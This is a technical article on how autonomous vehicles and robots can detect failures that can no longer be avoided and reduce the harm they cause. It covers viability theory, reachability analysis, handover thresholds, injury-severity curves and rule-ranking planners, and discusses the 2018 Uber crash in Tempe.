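# Unavoidable failures in autonomous systems: reducing the harm and preventing repetition

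## How a failure becomes unavoidable

An autonomous system's failure is unavoidable when it has not yet happened but the system can no longer prevent it. A car may be too close to an obstacle to stop, a walking robot may have tipped too far to get a foot back under itself, or a software agent may have sent a deletion command it cannot recall. Most safety research in control theory and machine learning aims to keep systems out of such positions. A smaller literature covers what a system should do once it is in one, and how engineers can change it afterwards to prevent a repeat.

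The vocabulary comes mostly from control theory. A controller is the part of a system that turns observations into actions. Engineers may write it by hand or train it from data. The state is the information about the system and its surroundings needed to predict an action's result. For a car approaching an obstacle, distance and speed are often enough. An action is a single command, such as a level of braking. The failure set contains the states the designers want the system never to reach, such as the car touching the obstacle or a robot lying on the ground. A failure occurs when the system enters this set.

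A fault is a defect or disturbance that may lead to a failure, such as a broken sensor, a software bug or a shove. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) places a stage called an error between fault and failure. A fault can lie dormant for a long time. When something activates it, part of the system's internal state becomes incorrect, and that incorrect state is the error. Many errors never become failures, because a redundant component covers for them or the system overwrites the bad value before using it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes, however, that these terms have no consistent meaning across standards. It adopts the definitions in ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765:2017, under which a fault is the manifestation of an error, not its cause.

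In March 2018, a Volvo test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes one of the software faults behind this failure. Whenever the software reclassified an object, for example from "vehicle" to "bicycle", it stopped using the record of the object's earlier positions. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software reclassified her repeatedly and did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. The other Volvos of that model in the test fleet ran the same software, so they had the same fault without crashing.

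### Viable and unviable states

To avoid failure it is not enough to refuse, at each moment, to step into the failure set. Some states lie outside the set and still lead into it whatever the controller does. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, separate these states from the rest with viability theory, a branch of mathematics about systems that must stay within limits. Let x be a state, u a controller, and φ(t) the state that the system reaches at time t when it starts from x under u. The viability kernel is the set

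{ x : for some controller u, φ(t) lies outside the failure set at every time t }.

A state in the kernel is viable, which means that at least one course of action from it avoids failure for ever. Once a system leaves the kernel, its state is unviable. It has not failed yet, but every available course of action leads to failure within a finite time. Viability requires only that a suitable controller exist, so a badly driven car can still crash from a viable state.

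*A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) gives a toy example of a spaceship with numbered states, where state 5 is a crash. In states 1, 2 and 3, some action always keeps the ship from crashing, so these states form the viability kernel. In state 4, the ship is still intact but will eventually crash whatever it does. In state 3, the ship can survive but can never return to states 1 and 2. Viability guarantees that the ship can survive, but not that it can finish its task.

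*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) computes the viability kernel by elimination. It starts with every pair of state and action that does not fail immediately, removes the pairs that lead outside the current set of states, then removes any state left without a pair, and repeats until nothing changes. Each pass can move the boundary further from the failure, so a state can be unviable many steps before anything looks wrong. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) uses the term "critical set" for the pairs in which the state is viable but the action leads to an unviable state. The failure becomes unavoidable when the system takes one of these actions, even though the impact comes later.

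Whether a state is viable depends on which actions count as available. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) defines its "losing set" relative to a fixed, finite list of actions, so some states in that set might be viable if the list were longer. Viability also depends on how uncertainty is treated. Massiani and colleagues assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result. For systems that face gusts or slippery roads, they point to a stricter notion, the invariance kernel, which takes disturbances into account. Outside such a set, the controller has no guarantee of safety, but failure is not certain, because the pedestrian may still step back. Similarly, *Viability of Future Actions* defines a state as viable if the system can avoid failure from it with probability one. For any other state, this definition implies only some chance of failure,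 possibly a small one. Strictly unavoidable failures are therefore rarer than the size of the "unsafe" region on a diagram would suggest, and a real controller usually has to act on an estimate.

### A car that cannot stop in time

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) on a straight road with no room to steer, and its brakes can slow it by at most 7 m/s². Stopping from speed v at deceleration a takes a distance of v²/2a, here 225/14, or 16.1 m. At that speed, a state is viable only if any stationary obstacle ahead is at least 16.1 m away. If the sensors first detect one at 12 m, the car crossed that boundary about 0.27 seconds earlier and will hit the obstacle however hard it brakes.

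Full braking at 7 m/s² over 12 m reduces v² by 2 × 7 × 12 = 168, from 225 to 57, so the car hits at about 7.5 m/s instead of 15 m/s. Because kinetic energy is ½mv², the car hits with about a quarter of the energy it would have without braking.

| Deceleration over the last 12 m | Impact speed | Share of original kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 15.0 m/s | 100% |
| 2 m/s² | 13.3 m/s | 79% |
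| 7 m/s² | 7.5 m/s | 25% |

When the obstacle came into view, the collision was already certain, but the controller could still remove three quarters of the energy. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) bases its speed control on the same relation between speed and energy. When the simulated vehicle detects a collision scenario, its target speed drops to zero, even though in many scenarios it will still hit something. Energy is only a proxy for injury, which researchers relate to impact speed using separate curves.

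Some unviable states leave no room to reduce the harm. Massiani and colleagues model a robot that drives back and forth on a shelf. Once it crosses the ledge, it falls at a constant speed until it hits the ground and breaks, and no command has any effect on the fall. The value of protective action depends on how much influence the system still has between losing viability and failing. The car, unlike this robot, can still shed most of its energy in that time.

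### Why avoidance alone gives no guidance

A controller designed only to avoid failure has an objective with two outcomes, failure and no failure. From 12 m, full braking, coasting and accelerating all end in failure, so the objective assigns them the same value. The car's behaviour then depends on parts of the software that were not designed for this situation, such as a default setting, the order in which the program lists its actions, or a leftover reward for making progress.

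Discounting, the common practice of giving less weight to later events, does distinguish between the actions, but only by how long each one delays the failure. This happens to work in the braking example because full braking also delays the impact, from 0.8 to about 1.06 seconds. It may not work elsewhere, since a robot that staggers on for another second may land harder than one that sits down immediately.

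The same gap appears in the theory of safety filters, which are programs that check each action a controller proposes and replace the unsafe ones. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently permissive filter does not reduce a learning system's long-run performance. The paper defines the perfect filter only for states inside the largest safe set and assumes that all training starts there. Outside that set there is no safe action to substitute, and the definition does not apply. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that the optimisation problem inside one common type of filter may have no solution near the boundary of the constraints, and that such a filter needs a fallback.

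Engineers have to design that fallback. The drone in *Towards safe and optimal flight* (2026) recomputes its plan at every step. If the solver finds no feasible plan, the drone follows the last feasible one, and if it reaches the end of that plan before the solver finds another, it performs an abort manoeuvre. This is sound because every accepted plan must end in the viability kernel, but a drone that a gust has already pushed out of the kernel needs a different rule.

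According to the NTSB, the software in Uber's test car classed a situation as an emergency if preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second because Uber's engineers were concerned about false alarms. If braking within those limits could still prevent the collision after that second, the car braked as hard as they allowed. If the collision was unavoidable within those limits, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, and the designers relied on the human operator to intervene. In Tempe, the delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car struck the woman at 39 mph.

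The recorded speeds allow a rough calculation. When the emergency began, the car was doing 43 mph about 22 m from the point of impact. Stopping from that speed at 7 m/s² takes nearly 27 m, so braking within the software's limits could no longer prevent the collision. Police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it in about 21 m, barely short enough even without counting the time the brakes take to act. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to 17 or 18 mph, but with the limit on how quickly braking could build up, it would have been about 35 mph. The software withheld emergency braking only when a crash was unavoidable, and the NTSB found that this had increased the risk of testing on public roads. *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* (2019) describes an earlier algorithm with the opposite rule, which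 triggers emergency braking only once a collision has become unavoidable.

A controller needs a second objective for these states. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides one, using a harm function that is positive when the system violates a safety requirement and larger when the violation is worse. The controller does its task as well as it can while keeping harm from ever becoming positive. If no course of action can do that, it minimises peak harm instead. In the paper's demonstration, a humanoid robot that is pushed hard gives up its balance and falls away from a protected region representing a person. Peak harm is a debatable measure because it counts only the worst moment, so two collisions of equal force rate no worse than one. It does at least rank the rows of the table above in the right order.

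### Three tasks with different needs

Reducing harm before the failure, reducing it afterwards and preventing a repetition are separate tasks, and each requires different information.

Before the failure, the controller needs the present state, the limits of its actuators and an estimate of how bad each reachable outcome would be, all within a fraction of a second. It usually doesn't need to identify the cause. A car 12 m from an obstacle should brake the same way whether a dirty lens or a faulty classifier delayed the detection, unless the fault has also weakened the brakes.

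After a failure, the model that applied before it may no longer hold. Sensors may be broken, and the urgent facts are who is hurt, what still works and whether the machine is still moving. In Tempe, the car was travelling at 37 mph when the operator braked, 0.7 seconds after the impact. Viability theory is of little use here because Massiani and colleagues treat failure as absorbing, which means their model ends the system's history when it enters the failure set and doesn't distinguish between better and worse aftermaths.

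Preventing a repetition requires knowing the cause and having records from before the point of no return. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* frames the problem as finding how many time steps before the violation an intervention has to come. A change that affects only the steps after the point of no return can make the next failure less severe but cannot prevent it. Engineers have more time to prevent a repetition, and Avižienis and colleagues note that they usually correct development faults offline, after the system is back in service.

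Uber made changes of both kinds before it resumed testing in December 2018. It removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when braking would only make a crash less severe. It also changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, and to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. That result covers only one crash, whose details the engineers already knew. The software was also only part of the cause. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and that Uber's inadequate safety procedures contributed. When testing resumed, Uber put a second person back in each car.

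## Detecting that a failure can no longer be avoided

A protective controller should take over only once the ordinary controller can no longer prevent the failure, so the system needs a way to recognise that point. Fraichard and Asama's *Inevitable collision states* (2004) defines it for collisions. A robot is in an inevitable collision state if it will eventually hit an obstacle whatever trajectory it follows. In viability theory, this is an unviable state in which the failure is a collision. The definition accounts for how the robot can move and how the obstacles move.

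*The region of inevitable collision*, part of LaValle's textbook on motion planning, distinguishes inevitable collision states from states in which a vehicle is only trapped. A car that cannot reverse out of a dead-end alley can still stop there, so its collision is not inevitable. A small aeroplane that has flown into a cave cannot stop in the air, so it may have no way to avoid a crash. If so, the inevitable collision states include the whole cave and every state outside it from which the pilot can no longer avoid flying in.

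### Testing possible manoeuvres

The most direct check is to simulate manoeuvres from the current state and look for one that avoids the collision. A robot has infinitely many possible trajectories, so practical programs test a short list, typically full braking, hard steering to either side and a few combinations of braking and steering.

The car in the earlier example travels at 15 m/s and needs 16.1 m to stop when braking at 7 m/s². Suppose the space beside it is free and moving 2 m sideways would clear the obstacle. At a lateral acceleration of 5 m/s², this takes √(2 × 2/5), or about 0.9 seconds, during which the car travels 13.4 m. If the obstacle is 15 m ahead, the car cannot stop in time but may be able to steer around it.

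The driver can also brake and steer at the same time. Tyres have limited grip, so harder braking leaves less for steering. If the trade-off follows an ellipse through the two limits above, the best mix is about 3 m/s² of braking with 4.5 m/s² of lateral acceleration, which clears the obstacle in 12.8 m.

| Manoeuvre at 15 m/s | Distance needed | Time left if the obstacle is 20 m away |
|---|---|---|
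| Full braking | 16.1 m | 0.26 s |
| 2 m sidestep | 13.4 m | 0.44 s |
| Braking and steering together | 12.8 m | 0.48 s |

At 13 m, braking alone and steering alone both fail, but combining them avoids the crash. At 12 m, the combination fails too. A program that tested only braking alone and steering alone would wrongly report that the crash at 13 m was unavoidable.

These figures treat the car as a point that reaches its full acceleration instantly, and the obstacle as stationary. Real brakes and steering take time to act, and the car has to straighten up again before it leaves the space beside the obstacle. Someone may also be in that space. A real car would therefore usually need more distance than the table gives.

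Steering matters more at higher speeds because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, while the distance covered during a sidestep grows only in proportion to it. In this example, the two distances are equal at 12.5 m/s (45 km/h). At 30 m/s, stopping takes 64 m and the sidestep 27 m, so a test based only on braking would classify as unavoidable many crashes that a driver could steer around.

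Testing a list of manoeuvres can show that a crash is avoidable, because one successful manoeuvre is enough, but if they all fail, a manoeuvre missing from the list might still work. Wrongly judging a crash unavoidable matters little if engineers only want to keep a robot away from dangerous states, since the robot just avoids a few states it could have handled. The same mistake is serious in a protective controller, because the system may stop trying to prevent a crash that it could have prevented.

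*Determining the Nonexistence of Evasive Trajectories for Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Söntges and Althoff, presents a way to prove that a car can no longer avoid a collision. The method replaces the car with a more agile disc that fits inside the car's outline and can accelerate at up to 9 m/s² forwards, backwards and sideways. A program then computes a set of boxes covering every position and speed the disc could reach. At each time step, it expands the boxes and removes the parts blocked by obstacles. If no boxes remain, the disc cannot avoid a collision, so the car can't either. If some remain, the car may or may not be able to escape.

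They tested the method in a simulation in which the car ahead brakes suddenly while another approaches in the opposite lane. At the first of three moments, overtaking and braking were both still possible. At the second, overtaking was no longer possible, though braking might have been, and at the third the set was empty. Their unoptimised program took several seconds to look three seconds ahead, which is too slow for a moving car. The proof also depends on how the program predicts other traffic. In the simulation, it ruled out every position that the other cars could reach by braking or accelerating within their lanes. An empty set therefore means that no trajectory avoids all those positions, but the car might still escape if the other drivers react helpfully.

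### Working backwards from the failure set

The alternative is to start from the failure and find every state that leads to it. Lawitzky, Nicklas and colleagues (2014), in *Determining states of inevitable collision using reachability analysis*, do this by growing the obstacles in state space, which removes the need to choose sample manoeuvres. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, compute a closely related set, the backward reachable tube. For a time horizon T, it is

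{ x : for every control u, some disturbance d brings the system into the failure set within time T }.

A disturbance is anything the controller does not choose, such as wind or another driver's actions. To compute the tube, a program divides the state space into a grid and gives each point x a value V(x), the distance to the failure set, with a negative sign inside it. In simplified form, the program then repeats the update

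V(x) ← min{ V(x), max over u of min over d of V(x′) },

where x′ is the state one short time step later. The controller picks the action that leads to the highest value, and the disturbance then does as much damage as it can. At the end, the points with V(x) ≤ 0 form the tube. For the braking car, the first update adds the states in which the car will hit the obstacle within one step even at full braking. Later updates push the boundary outwards until it reaches the stopping distance at every speed. One computation covers all manoeuvres and all starting states on the grid.

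The difficulty is the size of the grid. With 51 points per variable, a grid for two state variables, such as distance and speed, has 2,601 points. A grid for four variables has 6.8 million, and one for six has 17.6 billion. Each additional car in the scene adds variables for its position, speed and heading. A humanoid robot with 20 joints has at least 40 variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, and no computer could store a grid that large.

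Earlier programs typically took minutes to hours, so engineers computed the tube in advance and could not update it when the road turned slippery or a new obstacle appeared. Weekly and Bayen's solver, running on one workstation graphics processor, handles a four-variable problem in 16 milliseconds with 31 points per variable. With 51 points it takes 0.22 seconds, nearly seven times as long as one cycle of a controller that runs 30 times a second. Weekly and Bayen state that computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables, and they recommend other methods for problems with more than four.

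One such method is to train a neural network to approximate V. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) trains networks in advance on solved examples. While the robot is moving, the network takes in the obstacles the robot's sensors detect and predicts a correction that is never negative. The program subtracts this correction from the measured distance to the nearest obstacle to estimate V, and so predicts which states still allow an escape. Because the correction is never negative, an error in it cannot cause a state that overlaps a detected obstacle to be marked as safe. The network can still misjudge states further away, where the robot has not yet hit anything but may be moving too fast to stop.

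Derajić's first four methods take their training examples from grid solutions, so they have the same limit on the number of variables. The fifth replaces the grid with a search over sequences of extreme commands, such as full acceleration or full braking, and works for systems with up to 13 state variables. Controllers used the first four methods' predictions to stay out of unsafe states. In simulations and on real ground and aerial robots, they avoided collisions better than controllers that relied on distance alone or on hand-designed rules. By contrast, SafeFall, a protective system for humanoid robots, uses a learned fall predictor to trigger a protective controller.

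The backward reachable tube is too large to be a good trigger because, like the region outside the invariance kernel, it includes states from which the system may still escape. To find the states from which failure is certain, we have to replace "some disturbance" with "every disturbance" in the definition, which changes the min over d in the update to a max. For states in the tube but outside this smaller set, the outcome depends on the wind or on what other people do.

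The set of states that might be inevitable collision states can be very large. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues point out in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* that a robot in a crowd would have to stop and wait far too often if it avoided all of them. They instead estimate the probability of a collision from each state and allow for the possibility that people react to the robot.

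### Unavoidable moments in recorded traffic

After a crash, investigators can remove most of this uncertainty because they know what everyone did. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses recorded trajectories to find the moment at which a collision became unavoidable. At each time step, the method holds the other vehicles to their recorded paths and searches for any sequence of braking, accelerating and steering that keeps the car under study clear of them for two seconds. The sequence must stay within the limits of tyre grip and keep the required gaps between vehicles. If the solver finds that no sequence meets these constraints, the collision is unavoidable from that moment.

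The model represents each vehicle by three overlapping circles that are wider than the vehicle, so it can miss a narrow escape. It can also find an escape where none exists, because it has no constraint that keeps the car on the road, although according to the paper one is easy to add. A trajectory that is safe for two seconds may also still end in a crash later.

The test uses the other vehicles' future motion, which a live controller does not have. It may therefore label a crash avoidable because of a gap that the driver could not see when they had to act. Yan and colleagues also assume that the other drivers would not have reacted to an evasive manoeuvre within the two seconds, so the test may label a crash unavoidable when another driver would have made room.

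Yan and colleagues designed the test as a reference for comparing real-time warning measures, and compared three of them on 5,050 simulated highway trips, 50 of which ended in a crash. Time-to-collision, the simplest, assumes that both vehicles keep their speed and heading. It often misses a car cutting in from the next lane because it considers only the vehicle directly ahead. The PEGASUS Criticality Metric assumes that the other vehicles hold their course while the car under study tries to evade them. In one simulated crash it gave no warning because the other car cut in more sharply than this assumption allowed. The Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric assumes that one other vehicle makes the most dangerous move it can. It caught the most dangerous moments but also raised more false alarms, for instance when a car in the next lane was being overtaken.

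They also applied the test to a real crash at a roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where an entering driver failed to give way. The worst-case measure gave a warning 0.7 seconds before the collision became unavoidable, the PEGASUS measure gave one 0.5 seconds before, and time-to-collision gave none. This is only one crash, but 0.5 seconds is longer than the car in the table has left at 20 m.

Other researchers use cruder tests, and the results are not comparable. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), which tests whether driving models react to hazards inserted into their path, counts a collision as unavoidable if braking at up to 8 m/s² along the recorded path cannot prevent it. When the hazard was half a second away, 22% of the samples in one dataset and 28% in the other were unavoidable. None were unavoidable when the hazard was further away in time. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which generates simulated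 crashes, counts a crash as avoidable if, at any sampled moment shortly before it, the car had either 5 m of lateral space or enough room to stop with 1.5 m to spare by braking at 6.5 m/s². In one setup, 40% of the crashes were avoidable with the simulator's built-in driver and 84% with a learned one.

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s with a stationary obstacle 15 m ahead and little space to either side. The *ReactBench-AD* rule gives a stopping distance of 14.1 m, so the crash is avoidable, but the *Teach-to-Crash* rule gives 18.8 m, so the crash is already unavoidable. A reported share of unavoidable crashes therefore means little without the braking limit, the permitted manoeuvres and when the test begins.

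### When to hand over

A live controller has to act on a probability. Let p be the probability that the failure is already unavoidable, and C the cost of a protective manoeuvre that turns out to be needless. Let Dn be the damage if the failure happens under the nominal controller, and Dp the damage if it happens under the protective one. Assume for now that the nominal controller prevents every failure that is still avoidable. The expected costs are

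- keeping the nominal controller: p × Dn
- handing over: p × Dp + (1 − p) × C

Handing over costs less when

p > C / (C + Dn − Dp).

With C = 10, Dn = 100 and Dp = 40, the threshold is 10/70, or about 0.14. The system should hand over even if there is an 85% chance that the failure is still avoidable, because a needless manoeuvre does much less harm than a late one. If the protective controller reduced the damage only to 90, the threshold would rise to 0.5. If it did not reduce the damage at all, handing over would never be worthwhile. The threshold is lower if the nominal controller sometimes fails in avoidable situations, because keeping it in control then carries an extra risk.

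The most serious way to get C wrong is to overlook that treating an avoidable failure as unavoidable can cause it. Suppose the obstacle is 14 m away and the car could steer into the free space beside it. If a protective controller brakes in a straight line instead, the car hits the obstacle at 5.4 m/s, and C has to include the damage from that needless crash. If that damage is 40, the same as Dp, the threshold rises from 0.14 to 0.4. The same problem arises when a humanoid robot drops to the floor to soften a fall it could have avoided.

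The harm from switching too late grows quickly with the delay. In the earlier example with the obstacle at 12 m, braking 0.1 seconds late raises the impact speed from 7.5 to 8.8 m/s, and braking 0.4 seconds late raises it to 11.9 m/s. Each tenth of a second of delay adds another 9% of the car's original kinetic energy to the crash. Without braking, the car reaches the obstacle in 0.8 seconds, so a one-second delay like the one in Uber's test car would leave no time to brake.

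Waiting can still be the right choice, because the next observation may show whether the failure is avoidable. The threshold above comes from comparing handing over now with never handing over. Suppose one more step would show for certain whether the failure is avoidable, but would raise Dp from 40 to 50. The expected loss is then 50p for waiting and 40p + 10(1 − p) for handing over now, so waiting has the lower expected loss whenever p is below 0.5. Real observations rarely give such certainty, so the best threshold in this example would usually lie somewhere between 0.14 and 0.5.

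The rule also needs an accurate p, which is hard to obtain for rare events. A controller that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If its predictor wrongly reports an unavoidable failure in 0.1% of them, it raises 36 false alarms an hour, almost all in ordinary driving. Yan and colleagues also note that a warning measure can have a low false-alarm rate and still be wrong in a large share of its alarms, so they report precision, the share of alarms that are correct, as well.

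A planner can avoid some of these errors if it keeps trying to prevent the collision after it can no longer guarantee safety. *Safe and Non-Conservative Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Benciolini, Fink and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner that first computes an efficient plan that accepts a small risk. Before the car carries out the first step, the planner checks whether there would still be a plan afterwards that avoids collisions for every movement it expects from other road users. If not, the car follows a fully cautious plan from its present position. If someone behaves unexpectedly and no cautious plan exists either, the planner minimises the probability of a collision or, in a variant, the expected harm.

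This last stage begins when safety is no longer guaranteed, which may be well before a crash is certain. The planner still tries to avoid a collision by looking for the course least likely to end in one. The paper reports tests of the method only in simulation. The method also estimates the collision probability using a model of the other road users, even though one of them has just done something the model ruled out.

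## Ranking harms and choosing which rule to break

The handover example used invented damage figures. To calculate real ones, a controller has to use quantities it can predict, such as speeds and masses, to estimate how severely people will be injured. It then needs a way to choose between options that all hurt someone or break a rule. Statistics can supply the estimate, but the choice also depends on ethical judgements that someone has to make in advance.

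### Measuring the severity of a crash

Crash researchers usually start from delta-v, the change in a vehicle's velocity during a crash. A car that hits a solid wall at 15 m/s and stops dead has a delta-v of 15 m/s. When two vehicles collide, the result also depends on their masses. If they move off together after the impact, conservation of momentum gives

Δv₁ = v × m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) and Δv₂ = v × m₁ / (m₁ + m₂),

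where v is the speed at which they meet. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses these formulas for a car that runs into the back of another. Suppose a 2,000 kg car hits a stationary 1,000 kg car at 15 m/s. The heavy car loses 5 m/s and the light one gains 10 m/s, so the same crash is twice as violent for the people in the light car.

Doctors and crash investigators grade each injury on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, from 1 (minor) through 3 (serious) to 6 (untreatable). A person's MAIS, the M standing for "maximum", is the grade of their worst single injury. Wang (2022), in *MAIS(05/08) Injury Probability Curves as Functions of Delta V*, links the two measures using US crashes from 2010 to 2015. Each curve is logistic, which means that the logarithm of the odds of an injury rises in a straight line with delta-v:

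p(D) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bD)).

For death in a frontal crash, a is −9.0422 and b is 0.1571 when D is in miles per hour. Every extra 10 mph therefore multiplies the odds of death by e^1.571, or about 4.8.

| Delta-v in a frontal crash | Any injury | Serious injury or worse | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph (32 km/h) | 55% | 2.3% | 0.27% |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 74% | 10.7% | 1.3% |
| 40 mph (64 km/h) | 87% | 37.8% | 6.0% |

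The earlier car, which saw an obstacle at 12 m, could brake from 15 m/s to about 7.5 m/s before the impact. If the obstacle is a solid wall, that lowers delta-v from 34 to 17 mph. On Wang's curves, an occupant's risk of death falls from 2.2% to 0.17% and the risk of a serious injury from 18% to 1.4%. Braking removes three quarters of the energy and more than nine tenths of the risk of death. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) reproduces an older formula by Joksch, in which the probability that a two-vehicle crash kills someone is (Δv / 31.74 m/s)⁴, so halving delta-v divides the risk by 16.

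Wang's database covers only crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing, so it over-represents severe ones. It records injury grades only for people in vehicles up to ten years old, and Wang had to leave out nearly two thirds of all occupants because their delta-v or injury grade was missing. The frontal curve also gives an implausible 18% chance of injury at a delta-v of zero. The curve is more useful for comparing two impact speeds than for predicting what will happen to a particular person.

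Delta-v also leaves out the direction of the impact. In a rear-end crash, two cars of equal mass have the same delta-v, but their occupants face different risks. *Cross-vehicle injury spillovers of ADAS functions* (2026) reports injuries to 21.3% of struck drivers and 12.8% of striking drivers in its sample of rear-end crashes. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) accounts for direction with weights, which are highest when the front of one car hits the side of another, lower for head-on crashes and lowest for rear-end ones. The designers choose these weights, so the score partly reflects their judgement.

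Injuries to people outside the car need separate curves, because a pedestrian's injuries depend on the impact speed, the pedestrian's age and the type of vehicle. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* puts pedestrians and occupants on one scale with two cost functions of the same form. One is based on the speed at which the car would hit a pedestrian, and the other on how far the car's front would crumple against a barrier. The paper treats crumpling of less than 0.59 m as low risk, because shallower damage does not reach the passenger cell.

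MAIS grades rank injuries by severity but do not measure how much worse one is than another, so comparing the risks of different injuries requires a scale that does. Suppose one manoeuvre certainly causes a grade 3 injury, and another has a 50% chance of causing a grade 5 injury and otherwise causes none. The average grades are 3 and 2.5, which favours the second manoeuvre. But if a grade 5 injury is six times as bad as a grade 3 injury, the second manoeuvre's expected harm is three times that of the first. The crash data cannot establish how many times worse a grade 5 injury is.

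The designers also have to decide how to count several injured people. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* counts an event if at least one person suffers an injury of a given severity. In the collision between the heavy and the light car, Wang's curves give a 0.6% chance of serious injury to an occupant of the heavy car and 1.8% for the light one. With one person in each car and independent risks, the chance of at least one serious injury is 2.3%, almost exactly the sum. The chance of at least one injury and the expected number of injured people differ more at higher risks. If each person has a 50% chance of injury, the chance of at least one injury is 75%, but the expected number of injured people is one. Once one person is almost certain to be hurt, protecting the other barely lowers the chance of at least one injury, so a planner that minimizes that chance would give little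 weight to protecting the second person.

### Expected harm and the worst case

With a severity scale in place, a controller can compute the expected harm of each action:

H(action) = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × its severity).

Benciolini and colleagues give an example that shows why collision probability alone is not enough to choose between trajectories. One trajectory has a 40% chance of a collision with 10% severity, and another has a 30% chance of a collision with 20% severity. They say only that the less likely collision is not obviously preferable, but multiplying probability by severity gives an expected harm of 4% for the first trajectory and 6% for the second. A planner that minimises expected harm would therefore choose the first, while one that minimises collision probability would choose the second, where the expected harm is 50% higher.

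A worst-case rule considers only the most severe possible outcome, so it can disagree with expected harm, which multiplies severity by probability, when the more severe crash is unlikely enough. Suppose course A has a 40% chance of a crash of severity 10, and course B has a 3% chance of a crash of severity 100. Course B has the lower expected harm, 3 compared with 4, but the worst-case rule chooses A because its possible crash is less severe. Conditional value at risk is a family of measures between these two rules that average the severity over a chosen share of the worst outcomes.

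| Measure | Course A | Course B | Better course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 4 | 3 | B |
| Average over the worst 50% of outcomes | 8 | 6 | B |
| Average over the worst 10% of outcomes | 10 | 30 | A |
| Worst case | 10 | 100 | A |

The preferred course changes when the share falls below 30%. If a large fleet meets this situation many times, course B causes less total harm, which is the main argument for using expected harm. Choosing course A because a death is so much worse than a bruise counts the same concern twice if the severity scale already reflects that difference. A better reason to focus on the worst outcomes is that their estimates are the least reliable. If the true chance of the severe crash is 5% instead of 3%, course B's expected harm is 5, and course A is better on every measure in the table.

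A pure worst-case rule also often ranks all manoeuvres at speed equally, because almost any of them could kill someone if enough went wrong. The rule then gives the controller no more guidance than an objective that only distinguishes failure from no failure.

### Planning for the smallest violation

A car's designers also want it to keep to its lane, obey the speed limit and avoid damaging property, but it cannot always do all of these at once. They can rank the rules and have the planner break the least important ones first, instead of converting every violation into an amount of harm.

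The planner in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) takes a task, such as reaching a destination, and groups of safety rules ranked by importance. For each rule, it finds the parts of a trajectory that it would have to delete for the rest to comply. The total duration of those parts, multiplied by the rule's weight, is the trajectory's "level of unsafety" for that rule. The planner adds up the levels within each group. It then compares trajectories on the most important group and uses the next group only to break a tie. If trajectories tie on every group, it chooses the fastest.

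Suppose a parked van blocks the lane. The rule against collisions is in the top group, and the rule against crossing the centre line is in the lower one.

| Plan | Time in collision | Time over the line | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past and scrape the van | 0.5 s | 0 s | 60 s |
| Cross the line early | 0 s | 4 s | 62 s |
| Cross the line late | 0 s | 3 s | 65 s |

The collision rule eliminates the plan that causes a scrape, even though it is the quickest and never crosses the line. The planner then selects the plan that spends three seconds over the line instead of four. That plan arrives later, but speed is only used to break ties.

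The algorithm finds such a plan by sampling possible states of the car, connecting those the car can drive between, and labeling each connection with the violations it involves. The best plan is the shortest path through this network, measured by violations instead of distance. Reyes Castro and colleagues prove that the result converges to the best possible trajectory as the number of samples grows.

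The method assumes that the car can reach its destination and that the planner only has to choose which rules to break on the way, so it is less suited to a crash that nothing can prevent. Duration is also a poor measure of a collision, because in a model that treats an obstacle as just a region of the map, a car that drives through it faster breaks the rule for less time.

### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) remove both restrictions in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They developed the method for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A rule is any function that assigns a number to a complete outcome, including the movements of everyone on the road. The number is zero if the outcome complies and larger the worse the violation. The method treats no outcome as infeasible, so it still ranks the options when all of them are catastrophic.

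The form of each function matters most when the car has to break the rule. If a speed-limit rule returns 0 for compliance and 1 for any violation, a car that must briefly exceed the limit gets the same score whether or not it slows down again. If the rule instead returns the time spent above the limit, slowing down sooner lowers the score. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest using the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. A car that minimizes this energy avoids the collision if it can and otherwise brakes as hard as possible.

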